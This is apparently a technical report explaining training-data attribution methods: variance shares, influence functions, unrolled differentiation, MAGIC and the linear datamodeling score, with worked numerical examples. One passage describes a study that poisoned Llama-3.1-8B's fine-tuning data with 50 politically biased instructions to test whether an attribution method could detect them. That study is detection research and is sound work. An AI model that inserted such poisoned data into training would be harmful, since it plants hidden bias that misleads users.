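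| 50% | 4.00 | 5.00 | 80% | 4 points |
| 2% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 24% | 4 points |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |

In the last row, a laboratory trains every model on the same core data, so that data has a share of zero however much the models depend on it. A data set's share also depends on how much everything else varies. If the background variance were 16 instead of 1, a data set used in half of the runs would have a share of 20% instead of 80%.

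### An effect with no main effect

A factor can also have a share of zero when its values are evenly mixed. In this invented example, the probability that a model learns a phrase depends on which of two sets of initial weights and which of two data orders a developer uses:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weights 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

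Every row and column mean is 0.5, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for 100% of the variance between cells. Yet changing either factor alone always moves the probability by 0.8. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses a case with the same structure to reject first-order variance shares as a measure of causal strength, on the grounds that cutting a cause with zero strength should have no consequences.

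Each factor's total share is 100%. Its Shapley value is 50%, because Shapley values split the variance of an interaction equally among the factors involved, as *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) explains. The initial weights therefore have a share of 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the convention. Whether switching to the other weights would raise or lower the probability depends on the data order.

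The zeros also disappear if the mix of orders changes. If 90% of runs used order 1, the means for the two sets of weights would be 0.82 and 0.18, and the first-order share of the weights would rise from 0% to 64%, although the table would be the same. This is a numerical example of Lewontin's point about crossing curves.

Northcott's earlier paper describes a farmer who has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, gets a yield of 4, and can afford one improvement. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. Averaged over both greenhouses, the old and new strains each yield 5, so the strain accounts for 0% of the variance. The greenhouse accounts for 20%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the other 80%. Someone who went by these shares would buy the greenhouse and get a yield of 6 instead of 8.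 Northcott admits that nobody who could see all four yields would do this. The risk is greater for a reader who sees only the published percentages.

Researchers often test for interaction and, if the result is not statistically significant, treat the factors as additive. Douglas Wahlsten's *Insensitivity of the Analysis of Variance to Heredity-Environment Interaction* (1990) argues that these tests have much less power than tests of main effects, so they more often miss a real effect. Suppose a treatment adds 10 points in one environment and 5 in another, with equal numbers of cases in all four cells. The main effect is the average of the two, 7.5, and the difference between them is 5, but the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect would therefore take nine times as many cases. An experiment with only a few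 training runs could easily find a clear main effect and miss an interaction this large.

Changing the scale, such as from probabilities to log-odds, can sometimes make effects additive. Wahlsten warns that such transformations also change the causal model and can conceal useful relationships. Such a change would not make the effects additive in the table of weights and data orders, because an effect there reverses direction, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes can remove the reversal.

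### What a variance share does predict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* reports a rough consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability has very limited uses, but also describes several defenders. The most outspoken, Neven Sesardic, argues that philosophers accepted Lewontin's case too quickly. Part of the dispute is over an empirical question, whether interactions are large enough to matter. Lewontin had already objected that a small measured interaction does little to settle this, because studies usually cover a narrow range of environments and so underestimate interactions.

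*Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli, 2020) describes a factor's first-order share as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone fixed that factor. This forecast is exact even when interactions are large. But the average is over the values at which the factor might be fixed, and fixing it at one particular value can increase the variance. Suppose a score depends on the seed and a second factor. With seed 1, the second factor makes the score either 0 or 10, and with seed 2 the score is always 5. If all the combinations are equally common, the variance is 12.5 and the seed's first-order share is zero. Fixing seed 1 doubles the variance to 25, while fixing seed 2 reduces it to zero. The average change is zero, as the share implies, but a developer can fix only one seed. Lewontin gives a similar warning about holding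 the environment constant.

Puy and colleagues recommend using the total share to decide which factors can safely be fixed anywhere in their range. If a factor's total share is zero, changing it makes no difference anywhere in the population sampled, except in combinations that essentially never occur. But a factor with a small total share can still have a large effect in some runs. If only one run in 1,000 included the data set worth 4 points, its total share would be 1.6%, but removing it from that run would still cause a 4-point drop.

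Breeders use a variance share called narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the additive effects of genes, to forecast the trait itself. If it is 0.4 and a breeder selects parents that average 10 cm above the population mean, the offspring should average about 4 cm above it. Lewontin accepts this use. The forecast concerns selection among variants that already exist in the population, so it can't be used to predict what a new fertiliser would do.

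Under additivity, one can also work back from a share to an effect. For a factor with two values, one of which occurs in a fraction *p* of cases:

effect² = share × total variance / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For the data set used in half of the runs, this is 0.8 × 5 / 0.25 = 16, so the effect is 4 points. The row for 2% gives the same answer. Finding the sign requires comparing the two means, and an analyst who has those means could subtract one from the other to get the effect, so the formula is useful mainly when a publication reports percentages and leaves out the means.

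When effects are not additive, putting the total share into the same formula gives the root-mean-square effect of switching the factor across the sampled backgrounds. This follows from an identity that Gao and Zhao review, in which a factor's total variance is half the mean squared change from redrawing that factor alone. The formula gives the correct 0.8 for the initial weights. In the "either" and "both" games, with each part present half of the time, it gives 7.1 for A in each game, so, like the Shapley value, it does not distinguish them.

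For a first-order share to yield the effect of a particular change, then, several conditions must hold:

- The factors vary independently. Lewontin describes a causal path from genes to skin colour to discrimination in hiring to low income, which an analysis of variance would record as heritability of economic success.
- The factor's effect is the same in every background, including the one in which someone will make the change.
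- The analyst knows the total variance and how often each value of the factor occurs.
- The factor has only two values, or its effect is proportional to some measured quantity.
- The change replaces one value in the sample with another. If every run included a data set, the results contain no information about leaving it out.

Experimenters can make random seeds vary independently, but a seed has a huge number of possible values and none of them means "absent". The seed's share of the variance can therefore help predict what happens when experimenters redraw or fix the seed, but not what would happen if they removed it. For example, if the total variance due to the seed is 2, two runs that differ only in their seeds will typically score about 2 points apart.

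## What influence functions estimate

An influence function uses a derivative to estimate how a single trained model would change if its training data were different, whereas variance shares describe how outcomes differ across many runs. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find observations that strongly affect an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

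### The derivative and its formula

Suppose training multiplies the loss of each example *i* by a data weight *w*ᵢ. Ordinary training sets every data weight to 1, and deleting example *i* sets *w*ᵢ to 0. (The adjustable weights inside the model are also known as parameters, which avoids confusion with the data weights.) Any behaviour *f* of the trained model is then a function of the data weights, with this first-order Taylor expansion around ordinary training:

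*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ) × (*w*ᵢ − 1)

Here *f*(1) is the behaviour after training on all the data, and ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ is the influence function of example *i*. Deleting example *i* lowers its weight *w*ᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is −∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ. The method predicts the effect of deleting a group by summing the predictions for its members, which assumes that their effects are additive.

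The derivative has a simple formula if the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training reaches that point. There, the gradients of the examples' losses cancel out. Lowering one example's data weight upsets the balance, and the parameters move until the gradients cancel again. Working out that movement gives:

forecast change in *f* = ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

- *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i*'s loss, the direction in which a change of parameters raises that loss fastest.
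- *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Multiplying *g*ᵢ by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives the movement of the parameters, which is large in flat directions and small in steep ones.
- ∇*f* is the gradient of the behaviour, which converts the movement into a change in *f*.

### Linear regression

For example, a line through the origin, fitted by least squares to three points at (1, 2) and one at (3, 2), has a slope of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, *H* is the sum of the squared *x* values, which is 12. Deleting one of the points at (1, 2) changes the slope by −0.091, and the formula gives an estimate of −0.083. Deleting the point at (3, 2) raises the slope by 1, but the estimate is only 0.25.

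The forecast is too small because deleting a point also removes its contribution to the curvature, while the formula keeps *H* unchanged. In this example, a point's leverage *h* is its squared *x* value divided by 12, which is 0.75 for the distant point and 0.083 for each of the others. In least squares, the forecast change in the slope is always 1 − *h* times the true change. The leverages sum to the number of parameters, so with 1,000 examples the average leverage is 1% for 10 parameters and 50% for 500. With 10 parameters, the forecasts are usually very close to the true changes.

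A Newton step corrects this by recalculating *H* without the deleted examples, which makes the forecast exact for least squares. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every group, and its forecasts are no longer additive. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a compromise that takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. They tested it on logistic regression with image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled ones came close to the true values.

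Rescaling corrects each example's own effect but doesn't account for interactions between examples. If the data contain two copies of the point at (3, 2), deleting one raises the slope by 0.14 and deleting both raises it by 1.14. The rescaled forecast is exact for deleting one copy, but for deleting both it is 0.29, a quarter of the true effect. This is a milder version of the "either" game, in which the presence of each part makes the other look unimportant.

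In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analyze logistic regression on random data with *n* examples and *d* parameters, where *n* is much larger than *d*². They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the typical error in the estimated parameters after one deletion scales as *d*/*n*² for the Newton step and *d*^1.5/*n*² for the influence function. The result does not cover large neural networks, which often have more parameters than examples and whose loss is not convex.

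### What the formula estimates in a deep network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. One part, called the warm-start gap, arises because a deep network's loss has many low points. Influence functions describe a small movement from the current low point, but retraining from scratch may end at another.

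The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The curvature may be negative in some directions, so engineers replace *H* with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that cannot have negative curvature. In flat directions the curvature is still close to zero, and dividing by it gives very large parameter movements. If λ is 0.001 and the curvature is 0.0001, damping reduces the multiplier from 10,000 to about 909. In effect, damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.

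Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The gradients do not sum to zero at that point, so training further would change the model even with no example deleted. Bae and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the non-convergence gap, and consider influence functions right to exclude the effect of the extra training. The two remaining parts are linearisation error, from using a derivative to estimate the effect of a full deletion, and solver error, from approximating *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ because *H* is too large to invert.

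They measured all five parts by deleting 20 random examples, one at a time, in each of a range of models. In regularised logistic regression, every part was small. In the neural networks, the first three dominated. Bae and colleagues concluded that the standard estimate answers a different question, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises:

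(1/*n*) Σ *D*ⱼ(new output, old output) − (1/*n*) × (loss on example *i*) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ_old‖²

The Bregman divergence *D*ⱼ measures how far the model's output on training example *j* has moved from its old value. For common losses, minimising this term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. The middle term favours a higher loss on example *i*, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their old values, θ_old. The PBRF describes a small edit to a finished model that weakens its fit to one example and changes everything else as little as possible.

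The table gives the correlation between the influence-function forecast and the change in test loss under three procedures, for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
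| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, correlations below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance, but the correlations in the PBRF column are far higher than the others. Rankings matched less well for three networks, with PBRF rank correlations of 0.52 (LeNet), 0.76 (ResNet-20) and 0.77 (VGG13). Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rose sharply as they deleted more examples, so the match is best for small changes.

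*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* argues that the PBRF is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is weaker evidence about removal, because it matches none of the four interventions from the start of this report. If a chatbot learned the phrase "little goblin" from 500 replies, the PBRF for one reply would hold the chatbot's output on the other 499 close to what it is now. Retraining without that reply could change the whole training run.

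*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF interpretation and the damped formula for language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups of examples and judges forecasts against it instead of against retraining. A method can do very well by that standard and still fail to predict what a retrained model would do.

### Differentiating through the training run

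Unrolling calculates the derivative from the training steps themselves, without assuming that training reached a minimum. Let *r*ₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step *t* change as example *i*'s data weight is lowered. For plain stochastic gradient descent it follows a simple rule:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = (*I* − η*H*ₜ) *r*ₜ + (η/*B*) *g*ᵢ

Here η is the learning rate (the size of each step), *B* is the number of examples in a batch, *H*ₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *r*ₜ unchanged. The last term applies only when the batch contains example *i*. The first term carries forward the effect of the example's earlier appearances, which In-Run Data Shapley does not do. If an identical document appears later, the curvature of its loss shrinks the effect of leaving out the earlier one.

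With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies an earlier effect by 0.9, so 0.5% is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% is left. An example's effect therefore depends on when it appears in training, especially in directions with high curvature. If the example has the same gradient at each of *K* steps, and the learning rate η and curvature σ stay constant, its total effect is proportional to [1 − (1 − ησ)^*K*] / σ. As *K* grows, this approaches 1/σ, the inverse-Hessian formula for a single direction.

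Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, show that for shorter runs the result resembles damping with λ = 1/(η*K*), so damping roughly imitates stopping early. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that unrolling converges to the influence function, apart from a component in perfectly flat directions, if the learning rate decays suitably and training settles into a local minimum. In a regression task on concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' forecasts reached about 90% late in training. This gives the inverse-Hessian formula some justification in deep networks, but only for runs long enough to settle.

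Ordinary unrolling has to store the model at every step. SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, needs only about six saved models because it divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. It can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. But it estimates an average over random batch selections, so it does not recover exactly what happened in one run.

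### How MAGIC works

The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom calculates the derivative exactly for one run. The rule for *r*ₜ moves forward through training and needs a separate calculation for each example. MAGIC works backwards, so one pass covers every training example for one chosen behaviour:

1. Train the model with every random draw fixed, saving some of the intermediate states.
2. Calculate how sensitive the behaviour is to each number in the final state, which includes the parameters and any running averages the training algorithm keeps.
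3. Go back one step and recover the earlier state and its batch. Calculate how changing each example's data weight would have altered that update, and multiply by the sensitivity from the step after it. This is the example's contribution through that step.
4. Use the chain rule to convert the sensitivity to the later state into sensitivity to the earlier one, then repeat from step 3 until the start of training.
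5. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, the algorithm underlying MAGIC, which avoids storing every training state. REPLAY divides training into *k* segments, saves the state at the start of each, and reruns a segment when it needs the states inside, dividing it further if necessary. For a run of 1,024 steps with *k* = 32, it holds roughly 64 states at a time and performs about as many forward steps as three training runs. In practice, a full MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each new test example.

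The derivative is exact, but it gives only a straight-line approximation of the effect of deletion. In the regression example, the exact derivative is 0.25 for a point whose deletion changes the slope by 1. MAGIC's forecasts were almost perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and less accurate when they removed more.

### Why training must be smooth

For a smooth training process, doubling a small change in an example's data weight, *w*, roughly doubles the change in the behaviour. The derivative is a useful guide to larger changes only if it stays fairly constant as *w* changes. Suppose the behaviour equals *w* + 0.1 sin(100*w*), with the angle in radians. Lowering *w* from 1 to 0 reduces the behaviour by 0.95, but the sine term is so steep at *w* = 1 that extrapolating from the exact derivative there gives a fall of 9.6.

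Standard training is often not smooth in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through ordinary training runs were often infinite or of little use. Their smoothness test trains one model on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. It checks whether each parameter moves in the same direction at both steps, and gives a score between −1 and 1. For a small image classifier, they improved smoothness by making the network wider, scaling down its final output and moving its normalisation layers (which keep signals in a standard range) ahead of the nonlinear operations. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

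If no smooth version is available, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the influence of data used in those steps. With either approach, the forecast applies to the adjusted training process, so a developer who normally trains differently would need to check that it also holds for their usual process.

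### Error that no data score can remove

Even a perfect derivative for one run may be a poor forecast for another. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

average of (forecast − *f*)² = (forecast − average *f*)² + variance of *f*

The averages are over fresh runs on the same data. The first term is the reducible error, which a better attribution method could bring to zero. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from training randomness and is the same for every method.

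Suppose a test loss varies between fresh runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and deleting an example raises its average by 0.001. A perfect forecast of the average would still miss a typical run by 0.02, twenty times the effect of the deletion. An experimenter would need about 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it for the difference in averages to reach two standard errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this noise explains why influence functions often seem to fail leave-one-out tests. A low correlation in such a test may come from too few runs, so on its own it doesn't show that the method is wrong about the average.

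A forecast for one run with its seed fixed can in principle be exact. If a developer repeated three runs with their original seeds but without one training example, the loss might change by −0.030, +0.020 and +0.013. A perfect single-run method would forecast each change. If the three runs were representative, a perfect method for retraining with a new seed would forecast the average change, +0.001. A developer can estimate this average by averaging single-run forecasts over many seeds, but cannot recover the forecast for a particular run from the average.

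In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits and swapped the order of two images of the same digit. Existing methods gave one image a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. The paper treats this as inconsistency, which it is if the scores are meant to forecast fresh runs. But within a single run, the image's effect may really depend on its position.

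### Forecasting the whole distribution

Some decisions depend on more than the average effect of removing a training example. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will retrain once can count on a gain only from removing the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

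To forecast the distribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained several models with different seeds and shifted each by its own estimated response to the deletion. They then compared the shifted outcomes with the originals. The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make a test result vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed that it did.

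Panda and colleagues turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. Their score, μ, reflects how easily someone could tell from a model's test result alone whether its training data had included a given example. If μ is 1, this is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single value came from when their centres are one standard deviation apart. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then miss the removal 74% of the time. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect, but its size is relative to the noise between runs, so μ alone does not give the change in accuracy or loss.

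Using the single number μ assumes that the outcomes behave like two bell curves of equal width. Panda and colleagues prove that this holds in the limit when training consists of many nearly identical steps. It would not hold for their example of a 1-point gain in a tenth of runs, where μ would not show the difference that matters to the developer.

Their algorithm, f-INE, also avoids retraining. During one run on all the data, it compares gradients from batches with and without the example, so the "without" figures still come from a model that has trained on it. They tested it by adding 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. f-INE ranked more than 60% of these instructions in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. A model trained with the biased data gave more negative answers than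 one trained without it, so the instructions as a group affected its answers. But the experiment did not compare any single instruction's score with the effect of removing it.

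## Retraining on random subsets of the data

Any set of scores for training examples can be used to predict the effect of removing a group of them, by adding up the group's scores. Researchers test such predictions by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and comparing the outcomes with the sums. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gave this test its usual form and called the result the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

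### How the test works

1. Choose a behaviour, such as the loss on one test image, and calculate a score for every training example.
2. Draw a random subset of the training data. Its size is fixed in advance, and may be anything from half of the data to 99% of it.
3. Train a model on the subset and measure the behaviour.
4. Add up the scores of the examples in the subset to get the prediction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many subsets.
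6. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A result of 1 means that they agree exactly, and 0 is what guessing would give.
7. Do the same for other test items and average the results.

In step 3, the experimenter can use new seeds or repeat the original run's random draws. If new seeds and the choice of subset contribute equally to the variance, even a perfect method would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.7, unless the experimenter averages several models per subset.

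The LDS uses only ranks, so multiplying every attribution score by 100 doesn't change it. A method could predict that removing certain documents will raise the loss by 0.5, when the true increase is 0.005, and still get an LDS of 1.

Random subsets also seldom remove the groups that people want to delete. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 100,000 fine-tuning replies taught it the phrase "little goblin". Dropping a random 1% of the data removes about 5 of them, so the test never measures what happens without all 500. Even when the group is just two identical documents, either of which is enough to teach a phrase, a random 1% deletion will include both about once in 10,000 tries. An experimenter who trains 300 models has a 3% chance of seeing this happen.

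*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that if the true effects are additive, the ordinary correlation between predicted and true totals, over random subsets of one size, equals the correlation between the predicted and true effects of single examples. This holds for any subset size. A high LDS can therefore be evidence about single examples, even when each retraining removes hundreds of them. And if the LDS falls as the experimenter drops more data, the examples must be interacting.

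### Datamodels and TRAK

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) calculated their scores directly from retrained models. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They then fitted a linear datamodel to these margins, using a penalty that favours coefficients of zero. A classifier took 17 seconds to train on one high-end chip, so training all 300,000 on that chip would have taken about two months.

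Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on new random halves of the data and found a correlation above 0.99 between the predictions and the average measured margins. This is strong evidence of additivity for random halves, the setting in which they also fitted the datamodels. They then tested concentrated deletions, using the coefficients to choose which training images to remove for each test image. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen images (0.4% of the data) was enough to make retrained models give a wrong answer. When they mislabelled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

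These deletions show that the coefficients can identify groups of training examples that affect the output. But an answer flips whenever the effect is large enough, so the flips alone don't show that the datamodels predict the effect's size correctly. The predictions also remained correlated with the measured outputs on subsets that were not drawn at random, which is better evidence that the datamodels predict size correctly.

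TRAK is designed to reach similar accuracy with far fewer models. It approximates the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values, which turns the problem into logistic regression on the examples' gradients. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies a simplified Newton step, and averages over models trained on different random subsets. Park and colleagues report an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, on average. TRAK scores from 100 models were also about as good as datamodels from 50,000 models at finding small sets of training examples whose removal changes a model's answer.

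Another experiment used a language model, mT5, fine-tuned on short abstracts, and tested it on facts it had learned from them. Retraining without the abstracts that TRAK scored highest cut the model's accuracy on these facts by 34%. Removing the abstracts that stated the facts lowered it by less than half as much, perhaps because other abstracts supplied the same information indirectly. Someone who wants a model to forget a fact therefore can't rely on removing only the documents that state it.

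### Exact scores for a single run

MAGIC's forecasts apply to a single training run, so Ilyas and Engstrom kept every random draw fixed when they retrained. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model. The earlier methods they tried, TRAK and EK-FAC (an approximate influence function), scored at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

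The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which are designed to forecast the average over fresh runs. But their forecasts were also on the wrong scale, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. MAGIC's forecasts were close to the actual losses without rescaling, which the LDS alone would not have shown.

MAGIC's LDS fell as more of the data was removed, up to 20%, and Chen and colleagues report a similar decline. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, repeated with ten seeds, exact scores had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. When they fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 for both removal fractions. By the algebra above, the training images interacted noticeably and the passages hardly did.

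MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test item, but one pass can also produce the scores for any weighted mixture of test items, since derivatives add up. Chen and colleagues use this in two cheaper methods, MAGE and SPELL, which measure a limited number of mixtures and estimate the scores for each item from them. They tested both methods on 500 test items, with 1% of the data removed:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, stories |
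|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SPELL beat the other practical methods tested, but with a fifth of the passes it still reached only about half of the LDS. MAGE reproduces the exact scores more accurately. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its overall error was 16% of the size of the full table of scores, compared with 78% for SPELL, yet SPELL predicted retraining better. Test images with large scores dominate the overall error, whereas the LDS counts every test image equally. So a small average error in the scores does not guarantee good predictions for a typical test item.

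### Optimizers, learning rates and remaining steps

Many formulas that need less compute assume that the developer trained the model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most developers now use AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm that sets the size of each update using running averages of the gradients and their squares. Removing an example from one batch changes these averages, which alters later updates in ways the SGD formulas leave out. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that includes these effects.

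Their test was narrower than ordinary leave-one-out retraining because they removed one example from only one training step, then measured the change in the final loss. For each model in their main comparison, the table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

| Model and data | High rate, SGD formula | High rate, AdamW formula | Low rate, SGD formula | Low rate, AdamW formula |
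|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every row. The largest relative gain was sixfold, from a correlation of 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use. Lowering the learning rate often helped more than correcting the formula, but developers can rarely choose the learning rate freely. The Llama runs also lasted only 64 steps, all within a planned 100-step warm-up, so the learning rate never reached its nominal value.

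The formula replaces each update with a straight-line approximation, so larger updates produce larger errors, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. Deng and colleagues confirmed this on both digit classifiers. The formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, but much less well when many did. They also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors, so a developer could use them to identify unreliable scores.

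When choosing data during training, looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but the forecast becomes less accurate as errors accumulate. In one experiment, the developer's program scored each candidate example by its forecast effect *K* steps later and trained on the best-scoring half. The best *K* was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

In reinforcement learning, removing data also changes the data collected later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts over two rounds of training for simulated walking robots, letting the retrained models collect new data. Their method had an LDS of 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other. Including a term for the change in later data made almost no difference, so omitting it does not explain the low scores. Random variation in the newly collected data may be part of the reason.

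### A model that learns arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models while they were acquiring a skill. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families of equal size:

- **Worked examples** solve a two-step problem in the same format as the test.
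- **Primitive facts** are single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176, which never feed into one another.
- **Verbal procedures** describe the steps of a solution in English.
- **Code traces** write the steps as lines of a program.

The training problems combined operations in several orders, but never an addition followed by a multiplication. The 200 test problems all used that order, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main 152-million-weight model solved all 200 after a third of its training. Each score is an estimate of how one block of 512 tokens (words or pieces of text) affects the loss for the test answers.

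#### Whole runs and short windows

MAGIC failed on a full run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step back through the run. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10^53, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives, and their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from just 12 subsets, so a correlation below roughly 0.6 could easily be due to chance. The test therefore rules out the near-perfect accuracy that MAGIC achieved elsewhere, but not modest accuracy.

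Lee and colleagues got much better results with short windows. They started from a saved copy of the larger model, trained it for 100 more steps on new blocks, and scored only those blocks. To test the scores, they repeated the 100 steps from the saved copy, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time, with 48 different subsets for each window.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start | LDS | Spread of loss changes, as a share of the loss |
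|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |

The last column shows that the effects were small. In the first window, the scores ranked the subsets almost perfectly, but the typical difference between subsets was less than a thousandth of the loss. The number of problems solved also barely changed within the windows tested, so the scores predicted small changes in loss rather than the appearance of the skill.

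The LDS was lower for longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, but was 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding about remaining steps. Small batches also gave poor results, but those windows had more steps too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

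A simpler method, which compares each block's gradient with the gradient of the test loss at the start of the window, was nearly useless for predicting removal. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 on windows where MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99. Yet its ranking looked plausible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful.

Scores for a window of training also leave out the effect of earlier training. Lee and colleagues trained one of the smaller models on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code then solved 130 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Scores for windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 in both models, but they could not assign any credit to the code.

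#### Rankings that don't transfer

The scores applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or one numerical setting, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 for the scores. Changing the seed gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A developer who deleted the most harmful blocks from one run and then trained with a new seed would have almost no reason to expect those particular deletions to improve the model.

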